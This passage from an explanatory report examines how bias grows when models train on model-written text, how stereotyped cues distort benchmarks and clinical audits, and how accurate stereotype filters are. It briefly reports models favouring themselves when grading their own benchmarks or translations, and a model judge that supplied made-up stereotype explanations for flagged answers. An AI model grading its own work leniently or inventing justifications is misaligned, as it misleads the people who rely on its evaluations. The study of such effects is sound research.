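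They then derived a limit on how far a skew can grow. In each round, people add m new examples and the current model adds k. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model can exaggerate the skew in its own training data. Then the model's skew never exceeds the original human one by more than:

((m + k) / m) × δ

A simplified version of the argument shows where this comes from. Let b be the skew in human data, B the skew at which the growing dataset settles, and h = m / (m + k) the human share of new examples. Once the dataset has settled, the new examples must have the same skew as the dataset they join. The human part has skew b, and the model's part has at most B + δ. So at worst:

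B = h × b + (1 − h) × (B + δ)

Solving for B gives b + (k/m) × δ. The next model trained on this dataset exaggerates it by up to another δ, so the total exaggeration is at most (k/m + 1) × δ, the same as the limit above.

Suppose each model exaggerates the skew in its training data by at most 2 percentage points. If people write half of the new examples, the skew can grow by at most 4 points in total, however many rounds follow. If they write a fifth, it can grow by up to 10. If they write none, the formula sets no limit. The loop is stable, meaning that the skew stays near its original level, when models reproduce the skew of their training data closely and people keep adding new examples. A stable loop still preserves any stereotypes that are common in human writing.

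#### Early tests of the theory

Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit on images and text. In a dataset of photographs of everyday activities, they looked at activities where 60 to 80 percent of the people were women. The average was about 70 percent, but the first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women. With a δ of 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the figure had reached 95 percent when half of the new labels came from the model, and 97 percent when four fifths did. Activities that were mostly male in the data also became more male. In a test with pictures of animals, where the first model exaggerated very little, the skew grew by less than one percentage point.

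For text, they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They compared sampling, which picks each next word at random from the likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks, which were a sign of repetitive writing in this experiment. After 13 rounds, the average number per text had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, more than the formula predicted. The share of toxic text stayed level with sampling and fell slightly with beam search, so a loop can also reduce an unwanted feature.

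Today's chatbots normally sample their words, but this does not guarantee that the people they describe will be representative, as the generated patients in Docking and colleagues' study illustrate.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied longer chains, in which generators learn from the images of earlier generators and classifiers learn from the labels of earlier classifiers. A group that is rare at the start can vanish, because if one generator produces slightly too few examples of it, the next has less to learn from and produces fewer still. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, accuracy dropped by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared. The researchers found that a chain can harm minorities even when the original dataset is unbiased. People can add to the effect by leaving a service that works badly for them, because later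 models then have less data about them.

### Newer tests with language models

The theory concerns programs that label existing material, but language models also write new material, so several groups have tested the loop on them directly. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, a summary of an experiment with GPT-2 and American political news, reports that the model leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own text. Adding the new text to the old data instead of replacing it did not stop the shift.

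Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, repeated the news experiment with newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The model continued news articles, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. To imitate users who leave, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles each round. They ran the same schedule with real articles as a control, which separates the effect of the synthetic text from that of the changing mix.

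In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) returned to the Bias in Bios biographies with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one version of the experiment, the model completed the openings of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the model correctly classified men's and women's biographies. Their gap score is the average of the squared differences between those two rates.

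Both groups compared two ways of running the loop. In one, they kept training the same model round after round. In the other, they used the latest model only to write the data and trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. The table shows the results after three rounds for Wang and colleagues and after five for Proskurina and colleagues.

| Experiment | Start | Same model trained further | Fresh copy each round |
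|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, synthetic text: right-leaning continuations (%) | 55.9 | 71.4 | 64.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, real text: right-leaning continuations (%) | 55.9 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, completed openings: gap score | 13.2 | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, three examples: gap score | 13.2 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

In the political test, synthetic text added about 12 percentage points to the skew when training continued on the same model, but only 4 when each round began with a fresh copy. The skew was to the right, even though 60 percent of the articles in the first dataset leaned left. Wang and colleagues also found that keeping all the earlier data, including the real articles, slowed the growth of the skew.

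The last row of the table may not be a real exception. The gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to where it had started, but by then the model had become much worse at everything. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 42 percent to below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. A gap between groups can shrink because the model performs equally badly for all of them. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics questions shrank over the rounds.

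Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, so a developer who tracks only general ability scores would miss the decline. The first round supports this claim, since with completed openings the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly changed. After that the two worsened together, and by the third round the MMLU score had dropped by more than six points. Their other measures of bias gave mixed results. One doubled over the five rounds, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical version rose at first but ended lower than it began.

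#### Evidence against steady growth

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, present the best evidence that repeatedly training models on model output often does not strengthen a trait ("idempotent" means that repeating something has no further effect). They gave models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families a trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's output, another copy on the second model's output, and so on. The trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials with freely written documents. Where it did grow, the writing tended to become incoherent, in one case turning into rows of emojis.

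The main exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, each time to prefer the previous round's answers to the original model's. The trait grew reliably, while the text stayed mostly coherent. Starting each round from the original model nearly always prevented this growth. A company that keeps updating one chatbot on its users' preferences therefore takes a greater risk than one that occasionally fine-tunes a fresh model on synthetic text.

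These results conflict less with the others than they appear to, partly because a threshold of 15 points would miss changes as small as those in Li and colleagues' experiments. The traits were also artificial, so each fresh copy of the original model started without them, whereas it would already have any stereotype learned in pretraining. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) compares repeated training to the way human culture passes from one generation to the next, where learners fill gaps in what they hear with what they already expect. On this account, repetition should strengthen the expectations a model brings from pretraining and gradually weaken those added later. That would explain both sets of results, although none of these experiments compares the two kinds of bias directly.

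### Injected bias and ordinary synthetic text

Several of these researchers introduced the bias on purpose. Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they studied, Wang and colleagues removed left-leaning articles on a schedule, and six of the seven prompts that Li and colleagues used for gender drew attention to people's identity. This is a reasonable way to test whether a known bias passes from text to model, but it is much less useful for estimating how strong the effect is when a developer simply asks for more data.

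Two of the experiments come closer to that situation. Li and colleagues' neutral prompt, which they also used for the five-round experiment, is the kind of request a developer might really make. In the hiring task, it led to larger disparities than any of the six prompts designed to introduce bias. Proskurina and colleagues didn't inject bias either, and their gap scores still rose in most conditions. The effect therefore doesn't require deliberate injection of bias.

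Ordinary training sets differ from these experiments in other ways, some of which should weaken the effect. In the experiments, half or more of the data typically came from a single model writing about a single subject, and the models were small or, like GPT-4o-mini, are now old. A web crawl contains text from many generators and much human writing, and Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests that the human writing limits the growth. Mixing text from different generators may help less than expected, because stereotypes they share, like some of those in StereoTales, will not cancel out.

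## What stereotyped text does to tests and benchmarks

A stereotype in training data can change how a model behaves. In evaluation data, it leaves the model unchanged but may stop the score from measuring the skill being tested. A stereotyped cue can give away the right answer, or it can move a model to a different answer for reasons unrelated to the skill. If the test contains the same stereotype as the model, the model's mistakes may also count as correct.

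### Cues that give away the answer

Suppose a benchmark has 100 clinical vignettes, and the model must choose between two diagnoses, heart attack and panic attack. Each is correct in 50 vignettes. The patient is a man in 40 of the 50 heart attacks and a woman in 40 of the 50 panic attacks. A model that answers "heart attack" for every man and "panic attack" for every woman, regardless of symptoms, scores 80 percent, the same as a model that uses only the symptoms and gets 80 of the 100 cases right.

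A group-swap test can distinguish these models. The tester changes each patient's sex, including the name and pronouns, but not the clinical facts. The correct diagnoses don't change, so a model that relies on the facts should give the same answers.

| What the model uses | Original score (%) | Score after the swap (%) | Answers that change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patient's sex | 80 | 20 | 100 |
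| Only the symptoms | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Symptoms in 60 clear cases, sex in the other 40 | 92 | 68 | 40 |

The model in the last row diagnoses the 60 clear cases correctly and relies on the patient's sex for the rest, where sex again matches the diagnosis 80 percent of the time. It scores highest on the original benchmark, so a developer who chose by score would pick a model that stereotypes four patients in ten. If each diagnosis had equal numbers of men and women, relying on sex alone would score 50 percent, the same as guessing at random.

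Give-away cues are common in text that models write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied them in a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They gave GPT-4 and two other models from 2023 the instructions that crowdworkers had followed to write a well-known dataset for this task. Then they trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It should have done little better than guessing, which is right about 33 percent of the time, but it reached 72 percent on the crowdworkers' dataset and between 86 and 96 percent on the models' datasets. GPT-4, for example, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and a sentence with the word "swimming" was a contradiction 92 percent of the time.

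Swimming is not a stereotype, but in a separate word count Proebsting and Poliak found that the models' sentences linked men with violence, work and physical activity, much as the crowdworkers' sentences did. They didn't test whether those links gave away answers. They also checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94 percent of the labels, slightly more than for the human-written pairs. Most of the individual labels were therefore correct, even though the dataset as a whole gave the answers away.

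#### When the group carries real information

Some diseases are more common in one group, so a patient's group should sometimes affect a medical answer, though the swap test assumes it never should. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) argues that testers in such cases should compare a model's answers with clinically informed rates instead of expecting equal treatment. A doctor who gives some weight to sex when the symptoms are unclear may be reasoning well. The invented benchmark is still a bad test if its 80 percent exaggerates the real difference, as the generated patients in Docking and colleagues' study often did.

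Testers can avoid much of this problem by choosing their cases carefully. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of how models judge urgency in emergency departments, changes the patient's gender and name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies the same. It leaves out pregnancy and complaints such as testicular or ovarian ones, where a swap would make no sense. Other versions change only the name or only the gender, which helps show which cue a model responds to. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses new vignettes, written by clinicians, in which the patient's sex should not affect the list of possible diagnoses. If the list for a man then includes a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and the list for a woman has a panic attack instead, the difference is hard to defend. Tests limited to such cases can't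 examine conditions where sex does matter, and a model may stereotype there too.

### Cues that change the answer

A cue can distort a model's score without revealing the correct answer. This happens when an irrelevant detail about the patient changes the model's answer. Exams for people have a related problem, differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

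In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added each of six phrases, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", to the start of 150 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. They compared six models' answers to the original and altered questions, and the answer changed in 20.3 percent of the 5,400 comparisons.

Not all of these changes are bias. The program added its phrase to every question, including one about the statistics of a study. It kept any age it found and otherwise used 45, which makes no sense in a case about a newborn. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call their study a stress test, not a clean experiment.

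Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment in which repeating a prompt altered a clinical model's decision in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of cases, depending on the model. They call this rate the noise floor. A tester who doesn't measure it can't tell how many of the changes after a group swap are due to the group.

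When a test signals race and sex through names, a single name can also create an apparent difference between groups. In one part of their audit, Young and Matthews used only names as the signal, with two for each group. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as everyone else. The gap was only about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and Young and Matthews didn't test it formally. With only one name per group, though, they could not have told whether it came from the name or the group.

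Single striking examples are even harder to interpret. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a case in which adding one detail about race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis of a woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough. An automated judge had selected this case as a clear example, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often. The change may not have been a mistake, because the possible answers included sarcoidosis and tuberculosis, whose rates differ between ethnic groups.

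#### Stigmatising language in clinical notes

The best evidence that wording can change a model's decision comes from an experiment in which the patient's group was not the main variable. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write a neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatising ones. Some replacements cast doubt on the patient ("is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" in place of "still has 10/10 pain"), some blamed the patient for missing treatment, and the rest were insulting or relied on social stereotypes.

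Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained phrases of a single type (one, four or seven of them), and five contained a mixture of one to 21 phrases. Huang and colleagues combined every version with 128 demographic variants, which differed in details such as name, age, gender and race. That made 1,920 queries per model and condition, and they tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model chose one of four treatments. The most dismissive scored 0 points, the two in between scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100. The model also answered ten questions about its attitude to the patient, such as how much it respected them.

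All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the note was stigmatising. A single stigmatising phrase caused a statistically significant shift, and the shift grew with the number of phrases. Phrases expressing doubt affected treatment most, and phrases expressing blame affected attitudes most. Treatment changed most for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm the patient's account.

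Huang and colleagues measured effects on treatment with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and effects on attitudes with eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. On both measures, the wording of the note had a far larger effect than any demographic detail. The comparison is a little unequal, because a note could contain 21 stigmatising phrases while a patient's race takes one word.

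The experiment nearly isolates the effect of wording. Vital signs and laboratory results were identical in each pair of notes, but some of the history differed. In the sickle cell case, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and he also swears at a nurse. A careful doctor might consider a report of frequent overuse when choosing a dose. This objection is weaker for the phrases of doubt, which changed treatment the most, because many of them only turn a statement into something "he claims" or "he insists". The scale also counts more treatment as better, so the results show that decisions changed, but not that every lower score was a medical error.

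Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, which suggests that stigmatising phrases influence models even when they fail to detect them.

In a benchmark, two vignettes with the same facts can produce different answers because of a few verbs. If a generator tends to write that poor patients "claim" and rich patients "report", a tester may conclude that a model treats the poor worse when the model is responding to the verbs. A group-swap test would not reveal the problem, because it changes the patient's group and leaves the verbs in place.

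### Tests that share the model's stereotype

Suppose a model associates panic attacks with women. It writes a benchmark question about a woman whose symptoms point to a heart attack and marks "panic attack" as the correct answer. When the same model later takes the test, it makes the same mistake and is marked correct, while a model without the stereotype answers "heart attack" and is marked wrong.

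Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of advantage for seven models in *Silencer*, though not for stereotypes. They divided each model's score by the seven models' average, first on a benchmark written by people and then on one the model had written itself. On their own benchmarks, the models' relative scores were on average 0.103 higher in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. A model that was average on the human test would therefore look about 10 percent better than average on its own mathematics test. Most of the advantage (0.092 and 0.055) remained when people wrote the questions and the model supplied only the answer key, so the main cause was errors in the key that the model repeated when it took the test.

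Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, all three translated them into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Although the prompt asked for varied topics and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The advantage shrank when an independent program did the scoring, so much of it came from the models' scoring rather than their texts.

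These results support the argument about stereotypes only by analogy, but the argument holds if the model that writes a test and the model that takes it make the same mistakes. Stereotypes are mistakes that models often share, as the stories in StereoTales illustrate, so using a different model to write the test may not help much. Yuan and colleagues brought their generated benchmarks closer to human ones by combining several models, but this works best when the models' errors differ.

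A judge can share a stereotype as well. Adiba and Beheshti (2025), in *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, had several models score the bias in answers to medical questions. For gender bias in one set of Mistral-7B's answers, Mistral-7B itself gave a score of 0.023, GPT-4o gave 0.18 and a small Llama model gave 0.386. A bias score can therefore depend heavily on the judge, and a developer who used only Mistral-7B would see almost no bias. This is weak evidence that models score their own answers more leniently, because each score rests on 20 answers and GPT-4o gave its own answers a slightly worse score for gender (0.22) than it gave Mistral-7B's.

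### An audit with cases from a model and from an expert

Young and Matthews's November 2026 audit of pain management used test cases from two sources. They drafted six cases of acute pain with Claude, and one researcher edited the drafts, but no clinician reviewed them. They took another 50 from Q-Pain, a public dataset from 2021. A clinical expert designed those cases, and two other physicians reviewed a random selection. The audit is therefore a rare chance to compare evaluation data drafted by a language model with data written by an expert.

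The main part tested 17 models in 24 configurations, because some models were run with several settings. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, and the prompt either stated the race and sex or gave a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on medication. Young and Matthews compared each group's results with those for a white man in the same case.

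After correction for the number of comparisons in the whole study, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant. Under a weaker correction, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons, six were significant. All six came from Q-Pain and favoured Black patients. In four of them, a model rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a white man's. In the other two, a model offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. Changing the identity altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did.

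Six cases are too few for any difference to pass even the weaker correction, so the results do not show that the model's cases concealed a difference that the expert's cases revealed. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Each of the six cases can lean either way, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. All six lean the same way in two of these patterns, so the lowest possible probability is 2/64, or about 0.03. Correcting for seven comparisons multiplies that by seven, to about 0.22, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The largest difference in pain ratings was bigger in the six cases (0.33 points) than in Q-Pain (0.17), as one would expect from an average of so few cases.

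The two sets also differ because Q-Pain includes cancer pain and chronic pain and has different questions about medication. Testing whether the origin of the cases matters would require similar numbers of cases from each source, on the same conditions and with the same questions. The audit is good evidence that these models' pain ratings hardly depend on a patient's stated race or sex in short, simple cases, but it doesn't show whether cases drafted by a model are as good as an expert's.

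Cases from either source can have flaws unrelated to stereotypes. In a pilot, the six cases stated the patient's own pain rating, for example "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models copied the number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of their answers. The groups came out almost exactly equal because the models were hardly assessing the patients. Young and Matthews noticed this in the answers and replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour. In all 50 Q-Pain cases they used, the expert recommended offering the opioid at the low dose. A model that always gave that answer without reading the case would agree with the expert every time, so Young and Matthews don't treat agreement as a measure of good care.

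## Automated filters: word lists, classifiers and model judges

An automated filter scores each item separately and removes any whose score passes a threshold. The main kinds are word lists, classifiers and model judges, and many projects combine them.

### Word lists

A word list is the simplest filter. A program counts how many times the listed words appear in a text. If the list contains slurs and obscenities, one match is usually enough to remove the text. The program ignores context, so it treats a slur the same way in an insult and in a victim's complaint.

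Other lists contain neutral words for groups, and developers use them to find texts to examine more closely. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built such lists for gender, age and religion. They had GPT-4.1 suggest 300 words per group in each of 15 runs and dropped the words that never occurred in a large body of text. A person then checked the most promising of the rest and removed ambiguous words, such as "monk" for Buddhists, and words merely associated with a group, such as "European" for Christians. This left 142 pairs of words for gender but only 19 words for middle age, because few English words refer only to middle-aged people.

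Görge and colleagues also excluded personal names as too unreliable, which is sensible but limits what a list can find. A list with the word "immigrants" would catch "Like most immigrants, Mr Petrov does not take appointments seriously." It would miss a version in which only his name and accent signal where he comes from. It can also miss a stereotype when one sentence names the group and the next makes the claim about "them".

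Adding up the matches across a dataset shows how often each group appears. Görge and colleagues counted 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women in their test data. But Recasens and colleagues' experiment with men's and women's incomes showed that such a count can't reveal dataset-level patterns.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled. It reads a whole sentence or text and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the examples labelled as bad. The filter removes text that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, a developer runs the classifier on a separate labelled sample and counts the errors at each possible threshold. A lower threshold catches more stereotypes but also removes more acceptable text.

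A classifier's labels limit what it can find. Many popular classifiers learned from hate speech, threats and insults, and a polite stereotype resembles none of these. SDARE-Bench, the stigma benchmark, gives a rough idea of how much such programs let through. Its five harm detectors, which included OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's ShieldGemma, removed a total of 67 items. The finished benchmark still contains 1,911 items with deliberate stigma, and all but 34 of those carry a label for a specific stereotype, such as incompetence or dangerousness. Even if all 67 removed items were stigmatising, the detectors caught only about 3 percent of such items (67 of 1,978).

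That figure would be higher for ordinary text, because Fong and colleagues told the generators to keep the stigma subtle and avoid open hostility. Still, a dataset that passes an abuse detector may contain many stereotypes.

### Model judges

A model judge takes as input the text and instructions, which may include a definition of a stereotype, a few examples and a scoring guide. It returns a yes or no, or a score, often with a reason. The developer doesn't have to train it and can change the definition by rewriting the prompt. A judge can in principle infer an implied stereotype from cues such as the nurse who "was not surprised" when Mr Petrov missed his appointment. But it normally processes one item at a time, so it is no better than a word list at detecting patterns across a dataset.

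Görge and colleagues combined a word list with two language models. The list picks out sentences that mention a group. A small model then marks any sentence that might contain a stereotype, erring on the side of marking too many. A larger model checks the marked sentences for features that linguists associate with stereotyping, such as whether the sentence refers to a whole group or to one person, and whether the trait it describes is positive or negative. A formula fitted to human ratings turns these features into a strength score between 0 and 1, and the filter deletes sentences above a threshold. The larger model does not itself classify sentences as stereotypes, which Görge and colleagues hope will keep its biases out of the result.

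### How accurate the detectors are

In *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in exams. They collected 601 model-written texts for a large English proficiency test, and people labelled those that concerned only some test takers or might upset or distract test takers. Such texts can affect a test taker's score without containing an ordinary stereotype, so safeguards against bias tend to miss them.

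The best method gave a language model a few labelled examples and had it correct itself. It reached an F1 score of 0.79 on texts held back for testing. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of bad texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.79, about one flag in five would be wrong and the filter would miss about one bad text in five. A filter that misses few bad texts but raises many false alarms could also get the same score. Much smaller classifiers did about as well on texts from outside the original domain.

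Görge and colleagues compared newer tools on two kinds of text. One sample contained 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, with faulty ones removed. The other contained 134 sentences from Small Heap, a collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles that resembles ordinary training data. The table gives accuracy and macro F1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for stereotyped and clean sentences, so a filter that passes everything can't score well on it.

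| Filter | StereoSet: accuracy (%) | StereoSet: macro F1 (%) | Small Heap: accuracy (%) | Small Heap: macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2, a stereotype classifier | 93.4 | 91.4 | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| Perspective API, a hate classifier | 83.7 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety model | 76.5 | 60.7 | 68.7 | 53.8 |
| Görge and colleagues, small judge only | 93.4 | 91.9 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
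| Görge and colleagues, both judges | 93.1 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 72.0 |

Every filter did worse on the realistic sentences. ALBERT-V2 had the largest drop, and it scored high on StereoSet partly because its training data included StereoSet. A developer who relied on that score would badly overestimate how well the filter works on a web crawl. Llama Guard matched the small judge's accuracy on Small Heap but had a much lower macro F1, probably because it passed most sentences, including stereotyped ones.

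The two judges' advantage is real but slightly overstated. Görge and colleagues report each scored filter at the threshold that worked best on the same sample. For their own filter, that threshold was 0.69 on Small Heap. On another 150 sentences about age, all flagged by the small judge, the best threshold was 0.63 and the macro F1 was only about 60 percent. They also chose the 134 sentences partly because the tools gave conflicting results on them, so all the filters would probably make fewer mistakes on a random sample.

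More recent models have trouble with a different part of the task, recognising when a statement is not a stereotype in a particular country. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three small open models on short statements about groups. Each statement is a stereotype somewhere in the world, and the models had to decide whether people in a given country would recognise it as one. With English prompts about the United States, the models correctly identified only 13 to 21 percent of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes there. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, identified 13 percent. Switching to Chinese prompts raised the figure for Mistral, one of the small models, from 21 to 42 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's to 8 percent.

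This kind of error may not matter much in a filter, since few developers would mind losing a foreign stereotype. But it suggests that the models' judgments depend mostly on whether a sentence generalises about a group, and little on whether anyone in the country believes it. A model that judges sentences this way might also delete true statements about groups, although this test contained none.

### The filters in SDARE-Bench

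In Fong and colleagues' pipeline, the harm detectors and the model judge removed very different items.

| | Single queries | Group conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the harm detectors | 46 | 21 |
| Removed by the judge's thresholds | 3 | 117 |
| Left in the finished benchmark | 1,138 | 1,388 |

These figures don't give the share of items that failed, because another step came between filtering and release. A GPT model and a Gemini model had each written a version of every item, and Fong and colleagues kept only the higher-scoring version, or both if they tied. They don't report how many items they started with.

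They had chosen the judge by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its scores and the psychologists':

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |judge's score − expert's score|

Llama-3.1-70B had an error of 0.27, lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.36. With whole-number scores, an error of 0.27 could mean that the judge is off by one point in 27 of every 100 ratings, while the experts differ from each other by one point in 15 of every 100.

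This is fairly close agreement, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge recognises stereotypes. The average includes ratings for naturalness, clarity and coherence, which a model may rate well even if it misses stereotypes. The average also doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a judge that is always too lenient can have the same mean error as one that is too strict half the time.

The stigma threshold depended on the type of item. Items meant to contain stigma only had to score above zero, to keep mild cases. Control items, meant to contain none, had to score exactly zero. Items also needed at least 85 percent of the maximum score on all other criteria. A project that wants clean data could apply the rule for control items to its whole dataset.

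But it would then have a harder task, because Fong and colleagues' judge was told which stereotype each item was meant to contain and only had to confirm it. When they gave the finished items to eight other models without this information, the models correctly identified whether stigma was present in 69 percent of single queries and 74 percent of group conversations, on average. Most items do contain stigma, so labeling every item as stigmatizing would have scored 68 and 82 percent. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 89 and 98 percent. Naming the type of stereotype was harder, with average scores of 53 and 41 percent. All eight are open models, and some are small, so a leading model would probably make a better judge.

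### What the error rates mean for a dataset

A filter's effect depends on both its error rates and how common stereotypes are in the texts it screens. Suppose, in an invented example, that a generator writes 100,000 texts and 5 percent of them are stereotyped. A filter catches 80 percent of the stereotyped texts and wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest.

Of the 5,000 stereotyped texts, it removes 4,000 and misses 1,000. Of the 95,000 sound texts, it removes 3,800. That leaves 92,200 texts, of which 1,000, or about 1.1 percent, are stereotyped. In general, if p is the share of stereotyped texts at the start, r the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of sound texts that it wrongly flags, then:

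share left = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table compares this filter with a stricter version of itself, and with the same filter on a cleaner dataset.

| Stereotyped at the start; caught; wrongly flagged | Stereotyped texts missed | Sound texts removed | Removed texts that were stereotyped | Remaining texts that are stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%; 80%; 4% | 1,000 | 3,800 | 51% | 1.1% |
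| 5%; 90%; 10% | 500 | 9,500 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1%; 80%; 4% | 200 | 3,960 | 17% | 0.2% |

Halving the number of missed stereotypes means deleting another 5,700 sound texts. In the cleaner dataset, five out of six deleted texts are sound. Synthetic text is cheap, so a developer may be willing to discard thousands of sound texts and generate more, but someone with a few hundred reviewed patient cases needs to keep the sound ones.

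When any one flag is enough to remove a text, adding detectors removes more sound texts. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of sound texts and their errors are independent, together they remove 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, of the sound texts. Their misses overlap more than independent errors would, because most detectors tend to catch the same blunt examples and miss the same subtle ones. The 1,000 missed texts in the example, a fifth of the stereotypes, are therefore mostly the implied ones, and a second filter of the same kind would miss many of them again.

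### Flags that nobody checked

Projects can also use a model judge to count stereotypes without removing anything. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues did this in their audit, which added phrases about race and sex to medical exam questions. They compared the answers and explanations that six models gave with and without each phrase. GPT-4o mini, one of the six, judged whether the new explanation contained a stereotype in each of 5,400 comparisons. It flagged 3,128 of them, or 58 percent, although the answer had changed in only about 20 percent.

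An automated classification put 1,932 of the flags, or 62 percent, under "Other", so the subject of most flags is unknown. The largest named category, an unsupported link between a group and a disease, had 514. The classification also rated 2,549 flags as "clinically misleading" and 24 as "clinically dangerous". No clinician checked any of the flags, so the true number of stereotypes could be much lower.

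One published case suggests that at least some of a model judge's flags are doubtful. The case describes a 25-year-old woman who has double vision when she looks sideways. The model gave answer A when the patient's race and sex were not added, and switched to B with four of the six phrases that added them, those for a white man and for white, Black and Hispanic women. The judge flagged the switch for the white man and the Black woman, but not for the white and Hispanic women. Its stated reason for the white man was that the model might rate men as more prone to tumours. For the Black woman, it was that the model had played down multiple sclerosis because of her sex and race. The judge seems to have detected the change in diagnosis and supplied a stereotype to explain it.

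This is a single case, and the question was already confused because the program had put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" before the description of the woman. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recommend using the flags only to decide which explanations a clinician should read first. Models also make the opposite error. In StereoTales, they underrated the harm of stereotypes about education and income.

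### Sound text that filters remove

A false alarm does more harm when it removes text that is already scarce. The best-known example is C4, a large collection of web text whose makers deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including some harmless writing that mentioned being gay or lesbian.

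An average error rate can hide such a loss. In the invented example, the filter wrongly removed 3,800 of 95,000 sound texts, or 4 percent. Suppose 5,000 of the sound texts are about a minority. If the filter removes 22 percent of those (1,100) and 3 percent of the other 90,000 (2,700), the total is still 3,800. The developer sees only the 4 percent rate and doesn't know that the filter removed more than a fifth of the sound texts about the minority.

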